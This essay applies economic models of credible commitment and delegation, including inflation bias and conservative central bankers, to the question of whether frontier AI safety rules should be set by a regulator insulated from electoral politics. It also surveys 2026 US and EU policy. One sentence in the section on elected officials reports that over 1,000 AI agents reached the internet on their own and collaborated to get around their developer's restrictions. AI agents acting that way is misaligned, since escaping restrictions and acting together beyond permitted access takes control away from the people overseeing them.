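# Insulating AI safety rules from electoral politics: the credible commitment argument

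## Why governments break their promises, and who sets AI safety rules now

The credible commitment argument is that safety rules for frontier AI should be made and enforced by a body that elected politicians cannot easily command. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of developers build. A government can announce strict rules for these models and loosen them later because a rival country is moving faster, the industry lobbies, or an election is near. Many countries have already given such bodies control over interest rates and the prices that electricity and water companies may charge. The idea comes from economics, where it began with an explanation of why a competent, well-meaning government would announce a policy and then do something else.

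### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave that explanation its standard form and later helped win them the Nobel prize in economics. In one of their examples, the best outcome for society is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. If people do build there, though, the best course is to put up dams and levees, because losing the houses would cost more than protecting them. So the state says it will not protect houses on the plain, people build anyway, and army engineers then build the levees.

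Suppose, using invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 30 to the settlers, that levees cost taxpayers 50, and that unprotected houses would suffer flood losses of 100. If nobody builds, the total is 0. If people build and the state protects them, the total is 30 − 50 = −20. If people build and the state keeps its word and builds no levees, the total is 30 − 100 = −70. Once the houses stand, the state prefers −20 to −70 and pays for the levees. The settlers can predict this, so they build, expecting to gain 30 at taxpayers' expense. If they had believed the state, they would have expected to lose 70 themselves and stayed away.

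Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a policy that is best to announce in advance is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the government would still choose it at each date, taking past decisions as given. In their sense the levees are the consistent policy, even though they leave society as a whole worse off. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, use the label the opposite way and call the bailout inconsistent because it defeats the long-run goal.

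The mathematics fits in two lines. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in periods 1 and 2, and π₂ the policy in period 2. A government that chooses π₂ only when period 2 arrives treats x₁ as settled, and so it sets

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in period 1 would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

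The part before the multiplication sign measures how much people's behaviour today responds to the policy they expect tomorrow, and the bracket measures how much that behaviour matters to welfare. On the flood plain both are large, because the prospect of levees draws builders and the building does harm. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by deciding as it goes along. So anyone who applies the argument to a new field has to show that people there act now on the policy they expect later.

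A government does not have to be weak or corrupt to break its promises in this way. Kydland and Prescott write that the case against leaving policymakers free to choose is "not that they are stupid or evil". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), its background paper to the prize, explains that the result does not come from a conflict between government and citizens or from unforeseen shocks. A government that drops an AI rule to please a lobbyist has therefore broken its promise for a different reason, even if some of the same remedies would have stopped it.

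### Why a firmer announcement does not help

Repeating the warning does not change the minister's later choice. However sincere the minister sounds, the settlers compare −20 with −70 and know that the minister will make the same comparison when the water rises. Buol and Vaughan add that people learn from what policymakers did after the last flood and come to treat the announcements as cheap talk.

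Their other example, bank supervision, is closer to safety regulation. Supervisors might announce that they will close any bank whose capital, the owners' stake, falls below 5 percent of its assets. But once a bank falls below that line, keeping it open avoids the cost of winding it up. Bankers who expect this leniency let their capital run down. A 1991 law requires American supervisors to respond in prescribed ways when a bank's capital falls below set thresholds.

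The same problem could arise with AI. A government might promise to block any model that fails a safety test. But by the time a model fails, its developer has already spent heavily on training it, and blocking it would waste that money and perhaps give a foreign rival the lead. The government lets the model through, and developers who expected this had little reason to invest in safety. Whether AI rules really face this problem is disputed, and much of the case for insulating them depends on it.

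A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because whoever made it either can't break it or would be worse off for doing so. A government can make such a commitment by changing what it can do later or the consequences it would face for breaking the promise.

One way for governments to commit themselves is to pass a law that is hard to repeal. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after a two-year delay, which would make it nearly impossible to tailor policy to the moment. Buol and Vaughan mention a constitutional amendment against flood relief, and the economist David Henderson sees the US Constitution, enforced by independent judges, as an answer to the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that such rules have to be quite simple and so leave little room to react to events. That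 is a serious drawback for AI, which changes within months.

Reputation is a more flexible way to make promises believable. If a state has let houses flood before, people will believe it when it says it will do so again, and economists have shown with repeated-game models that reputation can make a government keep its promises under some conditions. Buol and Vaughan imagine a flood director so well known for keeping promises that he could help the victims of a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a building boom. But such a reputation belongs to a person or a government, and elections replace both. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration shifts people's expectations at once.

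A contract attaches a penalty to breaking a promise. Economists have studied incentive contracts that reward or penalise central bankers according to their results. A state can also sign a contract with a firm and be liable for damages if it changes the terms.

Delegation means giving the decision to someone who does not feel the temptation or can better resist it. The classic proposal, from the economist Kenneth Rogoff in 1985, was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The flood plain equivalent would be a commissioner who dislikes public spending so much that she counts the cost of the levees as 120 instead of 50. Building them would give her 30 − 120 = −90, which is worse than the −70 from not building, so she refuses, and settlers who know her views stay away. Delegation works here because her preferences differ from the public's, but this is also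 what makes it uncomfortable, since she will let people's houses flood if they build anyway.

She can do so only if the minister cannot order her to build the levees when the flood comes, or replace her with someone who will. Insulation is meant to prevent this through legal and financial protections that keep politicians from controlling a body's decisions.

### The tools of insulation

| Tool | Usual form | What it blocks |
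|---|---|---|
| Appointment | More than one person or institution must agree on the choice; the law may demand expertise or party balance | A leader filling the body with loyalists |
| Length of term | Long, staggered terms that outlast a government; governors of the US Federal Reserve have fourteen-year terms | A clean sweep after an election |
| Dismissal | For-cause protection: an official can lose the post only for misconduct or neglect, not for policy disagreement | The threat of the sack over a particular decision |
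| Budget | Fees or the body's own income in place of yearly appropriations | Starving the body of staff and money, or threatening to |
| Mandate | A narrow goal in statute, and power to act on it without a minister's approval | Orders to trade safety against other aims, such as growth or a lead over rivals |
| Reporting | Reports that go straight to the legislature and the public | A ministry burying or rewriting findings |

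The tools depend on one another. A regulator needs both protection from dismissal and a secure budget, because she may have to give way to a president who can fire her at will or a hostile legislature that can halve her staff next year. Reporting differs from the other tools because it exposes the regulator to criticism, so it limits her as well as the politicians. In the United States, Supreme Court rulings restrict how far Congress may grant for-cause protection from dismissal.

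### Who sets frontier AI safety rules in December 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office. (The EU has postponed some of the Act's other obligations.) The AI Office is part of the Commission's administration and has no separate legal standing or protected budget. The Commission itself has some insulation, since commissioners serve five-year terms and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments. The AI Office is therefore somewhat removed from national elections but closely tied to the Commission's industrial policy.

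American states have gone further than the federal government. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview for businesses, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents; New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws do little to insulate AI safety rules from electoral politics. Elected attorneys general bring the cases in California and New York. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that California also passed SB 813 in 2026, which gives a role to the state's Government Operations Agency. The head of that agency answers to the governor.

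The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a secretary can also reshape it until Congress writes it into law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk noted in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Actual practice may be stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If so,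 the government could drop that requirement as informally as it adopted it.

In September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord under which internal and external auditors are to assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has spoken of "self-policing", as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It has none of the protections in the table. The president appoints its head and can remove him at any time.

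Congress has passed none of the frontier safety bills before it. Hashim and colleagues count three serious ones, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models and place it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary sits in the president's cabinet. Other proposals use different departments that are also run by cabinet secretaries. The AI Kill Switch Act would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

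Some proposals at the edges of the debate do include insulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework, not yet a bill, for a National AI Charter Authority funded by charter fees, the budget tool from the table. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a proposal from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed for an independent AI safety agency. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has instead drafted a bill under which only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and only by persuading a federal judge, as Baker Botts explained in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Judges are among the most insulated American officials, but here they would protect developers from a hasty government at least as much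 as they would protect the public from a lax one.

The November elections make all of this less settled. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and from January they will run Congress opposite a Republican president who resists restrictions on the industry. Any rule they pass will face a presidential election in 2028. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, promised that under it Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but the credible commitment argument is about how far that safety should depend on a government's promise.

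People answer that in four main ways:

- Insulate the regulator: a body with most of the protections in the table should write and enforce frontier safety rules, so that no government can relax them under pressure.
- Keep the rules with elected politicians: how much risk to accept in exchange for what benefit is a political choice, and voters must be able to reverse it.
- Commit to investors: the promise that most needs protecting is the one to developers, that the state will not tighten the terms once they have sunk their money, even where this means locking in light rules.
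- Insulate only the fact-finding: a protected body should test models and investigate incidents and publish what it finds, while politicians decide what to do about it.

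## The case for an insulated regulator

The best argument for taking AI safety rules out of politicians' control comes from monetary policy. Economists have explained why a well-meaning government breaks its promise of low inflation, how much an independent official can help, and what the drawbacks are.

### Inflation that buys nothing

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, took up an example from Kydland and Prescott's paper and worked out what happens when the public can see through the government. Their government dislikes both inflation and unemployment, and it can push unemployment down for a while by creating more inflation than people expected. One common explanation is that workers agree their wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they allowed for, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more of it. Textbooks and lecture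 notes, such as those on MIT OpenCourseWare, usually replace unemployment with output. A simple version has two equations:

L = π² + w(y − k)²

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here L is the loss to society, which the government wants to minimize. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. Output, y, is measured from its normal level, so y = 0 is an ordinary year. The shock ε represents unforeseen events, such as a jump in the oil price (which would make ε negative), and averages zero. The weight w is how much society minds missing its output target relative to how much it minds inflation.

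The problem arises because the output target, k, is above zero, meaning society would like to produce more than the economy normally does. Barro and Gordon attribute this to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which leave people working less than would be best for everyone. If k were zero, the government would have no reason to surprise anybody.

People sign their contracts first, then the shock arrives, and the government sets inflation last. When its turn comes, πᵉ is already fixed, so it chooses the π that makes L smallest for that πᵉ. Setting the derivative of L with respect to π to zero gives

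π = w(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + w).

People know that the government will do this. They can't predict the shock, so they set it to its average, ε = 0, and put π = πᵉ into the formula, which gives πᵉ = wk. Inflation therefore averages wk, and because people expect it, average output stays at its normal level. Economists call this excess inflation the inflation bias.

Take w = 1.5 and k = 2, and leave shocks out for now. Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, the loss is 0 + 1.5 × 2² = 6. But by the formula, its best choice is to set inflation at 1.2, which lifts output by 1.2 and reduces the loss to 1.44 + 1.5 × 0.8² = 2.4, so it breaks the promise.

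People who understand this will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.2, the government's best choice rises to 1.92, and if they expect 1.92, it rises to about 2.35. This continues until inflation reaches 3, where a little more inflation would hurt as much as the extra output would help. With output at its normal level, the loss is then 9 + 6 = 15, whereas with zero inflation and the same output it would be 6. Society ends up with the larger loss even though the government wants exactly what the public wants and nobody has made a mistake.

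Once people have stopped believing a government's promise of zero inflation, keeping it does more damage than breaking it. If they expect inflation of 3 and the government delivers 0, output falls 3 below normal and the loss is 1.5 × 5² = 37.5.

In their companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) examined whether fear of losing the public's trust could replace a binding rule. They assumed that after a broken promise people expect the high inflation rate for one period and then trust the government again. With the numbers above, the government gains 3.6 now (6 − 2.4) by breaking its promise and loses 9 in the next period (15 − 6). It therefore keeps its word only if it values the next period at least 0.4 times as much as this one. In their own version the gain and the punishment are the same size, so a government that is at all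 impatient breaks a promise of zero inflation.

A government that cares only about its own time in office will cheat if it gives itself less than a 40 percent chance of being there next period. A known final date is worse. As Barro and Gordon pointed out, the government is bound to cheat in the last period, and because people expect this, it has no trust to protect in the period before and will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the commitment fails from the start. An American president in a second term is roughly in this position, unless he cares about the credibility his successor inherits.

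### A central banker who cares less about output

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, left the official free to choose policy each period but changed who held the office. Barro and Gordon had remarked in a footnote that results may improve if the policymaker's preferences differ from society's, and Rogoff worked out how far they should differ.

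Suppose society still puts a weight of 1.5 on output but appoints a central banker whose weight is 0.5. She has less to gain from surprise inflation, so people expect less inflation from her. The inflation bias under her is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Output is the same as before, and society's loss, using its own weight of 1.5, is 1 + 6 = 7. Without requiring a promise, this brings the loss close to the 6 society would have under a kept promise.

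The banker keeps inflation lower, but recessions are deeper under her when shocks return. Under an official with weight w, output moves by 1/(1 + w) of each shock. That fraction is 0.4 under a government with society's own weight, which absorbs the rest of the shock by letting inflation vary, and 0.67 under the banker. A shock that would have cut output by 3 therefore cuts it by 1.2 under the government and by 2 under the banker.

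The last column of this table adds shocks with a standard deviation of 2.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock that reaches output | Society's loss without shocks | Society's average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, weight 1.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 15 | 17.4 |
| Banker, weight 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 |
| Banker, weight 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12.0 |
| Ideal rule: zero on average, full response to shocks | 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 8.4 |

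The banker who cares only about inflation does worse than the moderate one. Rogoff proved in general that the ideal appointee puts a large but finite weight on inflation. With the numbers in the table, her weight on output would be about 0.4. The gain from delegation also shrinks as shocks grow. If the shocks' standard deviation were above about 6.7, society would do better with its own government, despite its bias, than with the banker whose weight on output is 0.5.

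The ideal rule in the last row requires writing down in advance how policy should respond to every kind of shock. The economist Lars Svensson proposed a simpler way to get the same result in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The bank keeps society's own weight of 1.5 but aims for inflation 3 points below what society wants. The bias then raises inflation back to zero, and the bank still absorbs shocks as fully as the government would. Herrendorf and Lockwood replied in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that this fails when the bias keeps changing, because no fixed correction can match it. Appointing someone with different priorities then helps after all. Their argument is probably the better guide to AI, where a rival's new model can suddenly raise the temptation to relax the rules.

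In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) recalls that referees of his earlier paper objected that a government can take away a central bank's independence whenever it likes. He answered that it is enough for independence to put useful obstacles in the government's way.

The model roughly shows how large the obstacles to a takeover must be. If people expect the moderate banker to deliver inflation of 1 and the government then takes back control, it would choose 1.8 and cut society's loss from 7 to 5.4, a gain of 1.6. Taking control from a zealot who held inflation at 0 would bring a gain of 3.6. If nervous markets and bad headlines after a takeover would do the government harm equal to 2, it will leave the moderate alone and remove the zealot. A body needs less protection if its priorities stay fairly near the public's, at least until a shock increases the gain from a takeover.

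### Safety in place of inflation

In the AI version of Rogoff's proposal, a government appoints a commissioner who cares more than it does about preventing accidents and misuse, and less about release dates or a lead over China, and who can refuse a waiver that a minister would grant.

In the strongest version of the argument, AI developers and foreign governments take the place of the wage-setters. Developers decide how much to spend on safety, and foreign governments decide whether to match the rules, before they know whether the home government will enforce them. If both expect leniency, developers skimp on safety and other countries loosen their own rules early, so the eventual waiver gives the country no lead. If the parallel holds, the country has taken on extra risk and gained nothing, just as inflation ended up at 3 with output no higher.

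Reputation is also a weaker safeguard here than in monetary policy. Barro and Gordon warned that people may find it hard to check what policy the government is following, which gives the government a reason to cheat and blame the results on something else. The inflation rate at least comes out every month, but there is no published figure for how strictly a government tests AI models. An official can pass a doubtful model without anyone outside the agency knowing.

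The drawback of delegation also applies to AI safety, because there are sometimes good reasons to bend a safety rule. Francis Fukuyama (2026), in the Persuasion essay *We Need An AI Regulator*, describes how the US Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give its Mythos 5 models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems, to a group of trusted partners so that they could find the weak points in their own defences. A commissioner who thought only about misuse might have refused, leaving those weaknesses for an attacker to find. The appointee in Rogoff's model would be more reluctant than the government to approve an exception, but would still do so if the benefit were large enough.

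### The race against the industry

The monetary model assumes that the government always has the power to do the right thing but lacks the will. *Regulating AI*, a chapter by Steven Callander (2025) for the National Bureau of Economic Research, considers a policymaker who wants to regulate well but loses the power to do so. For an established technology, he writes, policymakers can simply impose the best rules before the industry grows strong enough to resist them. Nobody yet knows the best rules for AI, and by the time policymakers find out, it may be too late to pass them.

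Callander thinks that laboratories can teach only so much about AI's effect on society, and that people will learn most of it by using the technology. If laboratory work could reveal a technology's dangers, regulators should hold the industry back until it had done so, as the economists Acemoglu and Lensman have argued. But another economist, Joshua Gans, has shown that it can even be right to speed up adoption to learn sooner. Developers may already know more about the dangers than the government does, but they have reason to keep quiet because they hope to profit from the technology. In earlier work with Li, Callander found that this information becomes harder to extract as competition increases.

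So the industry has to grow for policymakers to learn, and growth brings it political power. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson, who taught that the weight of organised groups predicts political outcomes better than opinion polls do. A voter who dislikes a policy but will not change her vote over it counts for little. A group that can deliver votes counts for a lot, and Callander lists four things that help it do so:

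- the number of votes in the industry and its supply chain
- how much sympathy the public has for its message
- money
- where its voters live under the electoral rules

Fukuyama notes that the crypto industry used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 American elections. The AI industry has begun to spend on politics in the same way. He mentions Leading the Future, an organisation that the investor Marc Andreessen helped create, which has spent significant money lobbying against AI regulation.

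Callander makes his argument without numbers, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose the harms become clear when the industry earns $300 billion a year, but the industry can block new rules once it earns $200 billion. The rule fails because the industry can block it before the harms are clear. Slowing the industry's growth delays both points without changing their order. It helps only if people also learn as time passes, for instance because researchers keep studying existing models. Otherwise policymakers must either learn earlier, through better testing or by forcing developers to share what they know, or make it harder for a large industry to block rules.

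Callander describes the second of these as driving a wedge between market power and political power, and an independent agency is one of his ways to do it. The legislature always keeps oversight of the agency, but supermajority rules can protect the agency from repeal. In the US Senate, the filibuster means that most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, so an industry that had won over only a bare majority of senators could not get the agency's powers repealed.

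The filibuster makes it as hard to create an agency as to abolish one. Neither party has 60 Senate seats, so creating one would take votes from both. The filibuster also protects only the statute, so a president can still appoint commissioners who share the industry's views. Other protections, such as long and staggered terms, matter more for guarding against that.

Callander says the risk of this approach is capture, in which the regulator could come to serve the industry it oversees. He thinks a new agency that deals only with AI would be less exposed, and asks readers to imagine how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the industry's malpractice of the 2000s instead of after. This thought experiment is weak evidence. The bureau's later history is also a warning, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president may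 dismiss its director at will.

A more modest option is for Congress to assign AI to an existing agency, clearly and early. Several agencies could claim parts of the field, and Callander warns that unless Congress does this, firms and activists will shop around for the friendliest one. Congress could also decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency, a choice he thinks matters a good deal.

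Insulation might also help competition. The first firms to succeed in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. Later entrants then copy the leaders' technology so the standards can't be used against them, and other approaches go untried. Callander regards this as pure waste. The harm could be greater if one of the untried approaches was safer. A regulator that the leading firms couldn't influence would have less reason to write their methods into law.

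He also sketches an alternative that needs no independent body. The government could keep the sources of political power in different companies, for example by separating the part of the industry with the most money from the part with many jobs and a popular message. Rival firms might then lobby against one another and reveal what they know in the process. This looks hard in practice, because companies such as Google already build the models, own the data centres and sell the applications that the public likes.

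A Rogoff-style commissioner is insulated to defend existing rules, but Callander's argument calls for an insulated agency that can write stricter rules later, when the harms are known and the industry is much stronger. Congress would therefore have to give the agency broad powers now without knowing how it will use them. Fixing detailed rules in law instead has a poor record even in monetary policy. Rogoff points out that Milton Friedman wanted the US Constitution to require a fixed growth rate for the money supply, and that this would have been a mistake because changes in how people pay for things later made the demand for money very unstable. Fukuyama expects that technological change would make any detailed AI rules in statute outdated almost at once.

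### The calls for a commission in 2026

Several prominent people called for a federal AI regulator in 2026, but not all of them did so to make policy commitments credible. If an ordinary department under a cabinet secretary could meet the need they cited equally well, that need is a reason to have a regulator but not to insulate it.

Most of Fukuyama's reasons are of this kind. He complains that the Trump administration's policy is chaotic and that nobody knows who has the final authority to make rules for AI, or on what basis. In February the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept the Pentagon and its contractors from using its models, and by the summer the Commerce Department was deciding who could have access to them. A single responsible office inside a department would end that confusion.

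His other main concern is expertise. He thinks the government knows far too little about AI to make good decisions, and that if it hires private firms to fill the gap, as it often has before, the big companies will capture it. He suspects the answer is a specialised regulator, because AI is so unlike other industries. He thinks Congress made a mistake when it gave trucking to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was designed for railways, and did better when it created specialised agencies for air transport. These examples don't settle whether such a regulator should be independent, since the Interstate Commerce Commission was independent, while the Federal Aviation Administration has been part of the Transportation Department since 1967.

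One of his complaints bears on insulation, though he does not make that connection. He believes the administration moved against Anthropic because it considered the company too "woke". If so, a protected regulator would have been useful for shielding a developer from a hostile minister, rather than for holding developers to strict rules under a friendly one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) comes closer to the commitment argument in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, which proposes a body along the lines of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Only one of its 16 short notes, which he calls preliminary and tentative, gives a commitment reason. He sees a good argument for making the commission independent, "to reduce political pressures in this domain", but adds that there are counterarguments, which he does not spell out.

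The rest of Sunstein's notes cover judgement, information and powers. He wants about five commissioners because a group deliberates better than a single head. The commission would report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation and could investigate companies, demand regular disclosures and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models.

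Two of these details would make promises harder to break, though Sunstein does not offer them for that purpose. He suggests that AI companies might fund the commission, which would then not have to ask Congress for money each year but would depend on the companies instead. He would also have it make rules under the ordinary procedures of American administrative law. An agency that wants to repeal such a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and defend its reasons in court, just as it did to make the rule. That can take years, which would hinder a new administration that wanted quick changes.

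Sunstein doubts that Congress can make the commission independent. He writes that recent Supreme Court rulings have consigned such bodies to the "constitutional garbage heap", though the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others survive. He suggests that the president could instead publicly agree to dismiss commissioners only for cause. No court would enforce the agreement, but he thinks it could still be important. It would have some force, because people are more likely to notice a president firing a commissioner than an official going easy on a model. But it would rest on reputation alone, and the president who takes office in January 2029 will not have made the promise.

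## The case for keeping AI safety rules under elected control

Supporters of elected control can accept that politicians often break their promises and still object to putting an independent official in charge of AI safety. They argue that outsiders could hardly tell whether she was doing the job well, and that voters could do little if she wasn't.

### A regulator without an inflation rate

The public can judge a central bank by the monthly inflation figure. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini model who should make which decisions, and they treat the central banker as probably the closest real example of the model's independent official.

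The model leaves out the convictions of officials and politicians. It assumes that both dislike effort and differ only in what motivates them to work. The official wants her professional peers to think she is capable, either because this leads to better jobs or because she values the reputation itself. The politician wants to win the next election, and voters will keep him if he does at least as well as they would expect of an average replacement, so he gains nothing by doing better.

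The result of a policy is the officeholder's ability plus effort plus luck, and outsiders see only the total. Let T be the variance of ability among possible officeholders and N the variance of luck. If effort a costs a²/2 and both rewards have a weight of 1, the model gives

official: a = T / (T + N)

politician: a = 1 / √(2π(T + N)),

where π is the number 3.14 and no longer stands for inflation.

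When T = 1 and luck plays no part, the official's effort is 1 and the politician's is about 0.4. When luck plays some part, a larger T makes the official work harder and the politician work less. The model therefore supports giving officials difficult technical jobs, where people are unsure who has the ability, and AI safety seems to be such a job.

The official and the politician both work less when luck has more effect on results. With N = 9, the official's effort is 0.10 and the politician's is 0.13. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring is no reason to prefer either of them, but in their formulas the official's effort falls faster, so with enough luck the politician works harder. An official who works for the esteem of her peers has little reason to try hard if they can learn almost nothing from her results.

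For the worst dangers of AI, the visible results of regulation may be nearly all luck. A year without a catastrophe could be due to good supervision or good fortune. Judging a regulator by how many models she blocks would reward her for blocking harmless ones. Counting minor incidents is better, but that number also depends on how many people use the models and how honestly developers report.

People also disagree about the goal. Alesina and Tabellini assume that someone defines the official's measure of performance in advance, which a government can do for inflation by naming a figure. People have not agreed on a figure for the acceptable yearly risk of an AI disaster, and they would differ over how much extra risk to accept for benefits such as faster medical research. In a version of the model where the policy divides gains among voters, voters do best with an official who has clear instructions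 about what is fair. Without such instructions, cautious voters may prefer a politician, who has to please a majority.

Defenders of insulation can reply that voters have no way to measure a regulator's performance either. Alesina and Tabellini argue that professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can. An experienced engineer can examine how a regulator tested a model without waiting for an accident, but only if the regulator publishes her methods. Relying on peers also creates a conflict of interest, because many of them, and many of the better jobs, are at the companies she regulates.

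### What voters learn before the election

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models officials who want to leave a legacy by making the decisions they believe in, and who also like being in office. An official may or may not share the public's interests. She knows which of two options is better for the public, while voters have only an opinion. A "judge", meaning any official whom voters cannot remove, makes two decisions in a row. A politician must win re-election after the first decision to make the second.

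Suppose that the option voters favour is right 60 percent of the time, and that 70 percent of officials share the public's interests. A judge who follows her own view in two decisions gets an average of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 right. A politician who cares more about staying in office than about getting her way chooses the popular option in the first decision, whatever she knows. Once re-elected, she faces no further election and follows her own view, so she gets an average of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 right.

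The elected official does much better if voters may find out before the election whether her first decision was right. Suppose another term is worth 1.5 times as much to her as making the decision she prefers. If the chance that voters find out is above two in three, she makes the right choice even when she privately prefers the other one, and the average rises to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. If the chance is between one in six and two in three, she still beats the judge, but by a smaller margin. Below one in six, she may go back to following public opinion.

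Some AI failures come to light quickly. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had reached the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, as Senator Bernie Sanders's office recounts in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Voters could hold that against a government that had let the company proceed with little scrutiny. But if a model helps someone design a pathogen, the harm might come years after a politician approved the model, when that politician has retired.

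Maskin and Tirole suggest leaving technical decisions to unaccountable officials, and they find a stronger case for such officials when feedback is slow, voters are poorly informed and information is hard to obtain. But they conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. Politicians are more likely to act on their convictions in those decisions, so voters can see what they believe and remove them if they disagree. Frontier AI safety is both highly technical and very important, so these conclusions conflict on who should set its rules.

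When results can't be observed, the case for Alesina and Tabellini's official is weaker but the case for Maskin and Tirole's judge is stronger, because the two are assumed to have different motives. A commissioner who mainly wants to look able needs a published score to motivate her, while one who cares about preventing accidents for its own sake doesn't. Rogoff's version of delegation depends on appointing someone with convictions, so supporters of insulation have to explain why a government that wants loose rules would appoint such a person.

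Alesina and Tabellini (2005) listed further conditions in an earlier draft. The last column of this table applies them to AI.

| Condition | Who does better | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| People are unsure who has the ability the job needs | Independent official | Applies |
| Organised interests have a lot at stake | Independent official | Applies |
| Time inconsistency is a problem | Independent official | Disputed |
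| Circumstances change quickly, or the public's preferences are uncertain | Politician | Applies |
| The policy has to fit with others, or the losers need compensation | Politician | Partly applies, since the rules affect defence, trade and jobs |

### Voters as the enforcers

In the flood plain example, the pressure to break the promise comes from the people who built there. Supporters of elected control think AI is different. If most voters want strict rules, and the pressure to loosen them comes from companies and from officials worried about China, voters can punish a government that gives way. They could not vote out an insulated regulator who gave way, and the government might avoid punishment by blaming her.

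Pandering to voters is harmful only to the extent that they are wrong, as Maskin and Tirole's numbers also illustrate. If the popular option is right 80 percent of the time, a politician who simply follows opinion in her first term averages 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, better than the judge's 1.4. A referendum on each decision would do better still, at 1.6.

Insulation can also keep the wrong people in office. If Congress created a commission in 2027, President Trump would nominate its first members. A Democratic Senate could reject his nominees but would probably have to accept compromise candidates, whose long terms would keep them in office after voters had chosen another president.

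Much of the campaigning in 2026 rested on the related idea that the public, not the companies, should decide. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders with 19 other organisations and five individuals. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked for a law to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and for compulsory independent audits.

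The signatories opposed self-regulation but left open whether a department or an independent commission should write the standards, so a supporter of insulation could have signed the letter. Their last request, that Congress let states go further than federal law, is closer to the argument for elected control. It would allow elected state officials to keep enforcing strict rules if the federal government stopped.

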